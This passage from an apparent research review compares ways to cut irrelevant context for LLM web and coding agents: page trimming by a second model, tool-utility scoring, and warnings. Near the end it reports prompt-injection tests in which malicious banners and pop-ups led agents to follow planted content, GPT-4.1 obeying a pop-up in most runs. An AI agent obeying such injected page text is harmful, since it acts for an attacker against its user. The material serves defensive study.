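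Trimming hurt success less when a better model did it. When GPT-5-mini trimmed the pages, it removed 61% of the text on WorkArena and 53% on WebArena. GPT-4.1 then scored 53.2% and 39.6%, close to or above its results with whole pages. Qwen's WorkArena score rose further, to 38.2%.

Cutting text by length alone was much worse. When the software dropped everything past about 5,000 tokens, it removed 44% of the WorkArena text and GPT-4.1's success rate fell to 44.5%. Success also depended on the trimming model's instructions. On 114 WebArena tasks, the success rate was 52.6% when the model was told to keep a line if in doubt, 47.8% when told to discard freely, and 39.5% when told only to find the relevant lines.

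The trimming model has to read the whole page, so trimming saves money only above a certain amount of removal. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and GPT-4.1-mini $0.40. If trimming removes a share p of the page, it pays off when

0.40 + 2 × (1 − p) < 2, so p > 0.2

Kerboua and colleagues also tried keeping each deleted line's identifier and role (such as "button"). The success rate was 53.9%, slightly higher than with the whole page, but this version removed only 22% of the text and so saved almost nothing. When GPT-5-mini deleted the lines entirely, the cost of the WorkArena runs fell from $55.60 to $38.10, which includes the cost of the trimming model.

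### Scoring each tool by its calls

A developer can also remove tools permanently after checking which ones help. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, define the marginal utility of a tool call as a difference between two probabilities:

marginal utility = P(task solved, given the calls up to and including this one) − P(task solved, given only the earlier calls)

Estimating the probabilities would take many repeated runs, so the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to read each run and judge only whether the difference was positive. A tool's total is the number of calls judged useful minus the number judged not useful.

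The researchers tested this on 25 software repairs in which the agent could consult the program's logs, the developers' chat and the project's tickets. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the logs scored +25, the chat −35 and the tickets −30. They then removed tools and counted the tasks solved.

| Tools besides the basic ones | GPT-5.3-Codex (of 25) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and tickets | 8 | 9 |
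| Logs only | 9 | 9 |
| None | 6 | 5 |

The counts match the scores, but the samples are very small. When the chat and the tickets were removed, one model gained one task and the other gained none. Even the loss from removing the logs could be chance. The evidence for a real loss is strongest if one model lost three tasks, the other lost four, and neither gained any, which would give p-values of 0.25 and 0.13 on McNemar's test. Iskandar and Gamez report that a second run of each set gave consistent results.

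The total also gives every call the same weight. A tool that returned nothing useful twice and then revealed the bug would score −1, although removing it would make the agent fail the task. Because the score depends on calls, it can't be used to identify a tool that lowers success without being called, as Paturi and colleagues' weather tool did.

### Removing clutter or telling the model to ignore it

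Telling an agent to ignore clutter can't remove anything it needs, because everything stays in the prompt, but it doesn't make the prompt shorter. FocusAgent allows a direct comparison between instruction and removal, though mostly when the agent is under attack. On 114 WebArena tasks, Kerboua and colleagues either warned the acting model about suspicious content or gave the warning to the trimming model, which then removed such content.

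On ordinary pages, trimming did not change the success of GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the warning, GPT-4.1 solved one fewer task and Claude three fewer. When the researchers added malicious banners, GPT-4.1 solved 34.8% of tasks without protection, 39.2% with the warning and 42.1% with trimming. Claude's success fell from 55.2% without protection to 49.0% with the warning and 51.8% with trimming.

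Trimming did not restore success when the distractor was a pop-up. It cut the share of runs in which GPT-4.1 obeyed the pop-up from 90.4% to 1.0%, but the agent solved only 2.0% of its tasks. The trimming model had deleted the pop-up from the text, including its close button, while the pop-up still covered the page and blocked every click. With only the warning, Claude could see the pop-up, never obeyed it and solved 20.2% of its tasks, compared with 1.8% after trimming. Showing the close button was risky in this test because it carried the malicious text. An ordinary advertisement has no such text, but a filter that hid it would also leave the agent blocked and unable to see why.

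With other kinds of clutter, an instruction helped when Paturi and colleagues tested unneeded tools, but it did not help enough when EconSkills tested an unsuitable skill. Instructions may work better when a model has misunderstood what it is allowed to do than when it has to recognise that a plausible text is unhelpful.

Training requires access to the model's weights and enough examples of the right kind of clutter. It produced narrow or small gains in the experiments on leftover instructions and desktop interruptions. A trained agent still receives all the unneeded text, so training doesn't reduce the cost of processing it.
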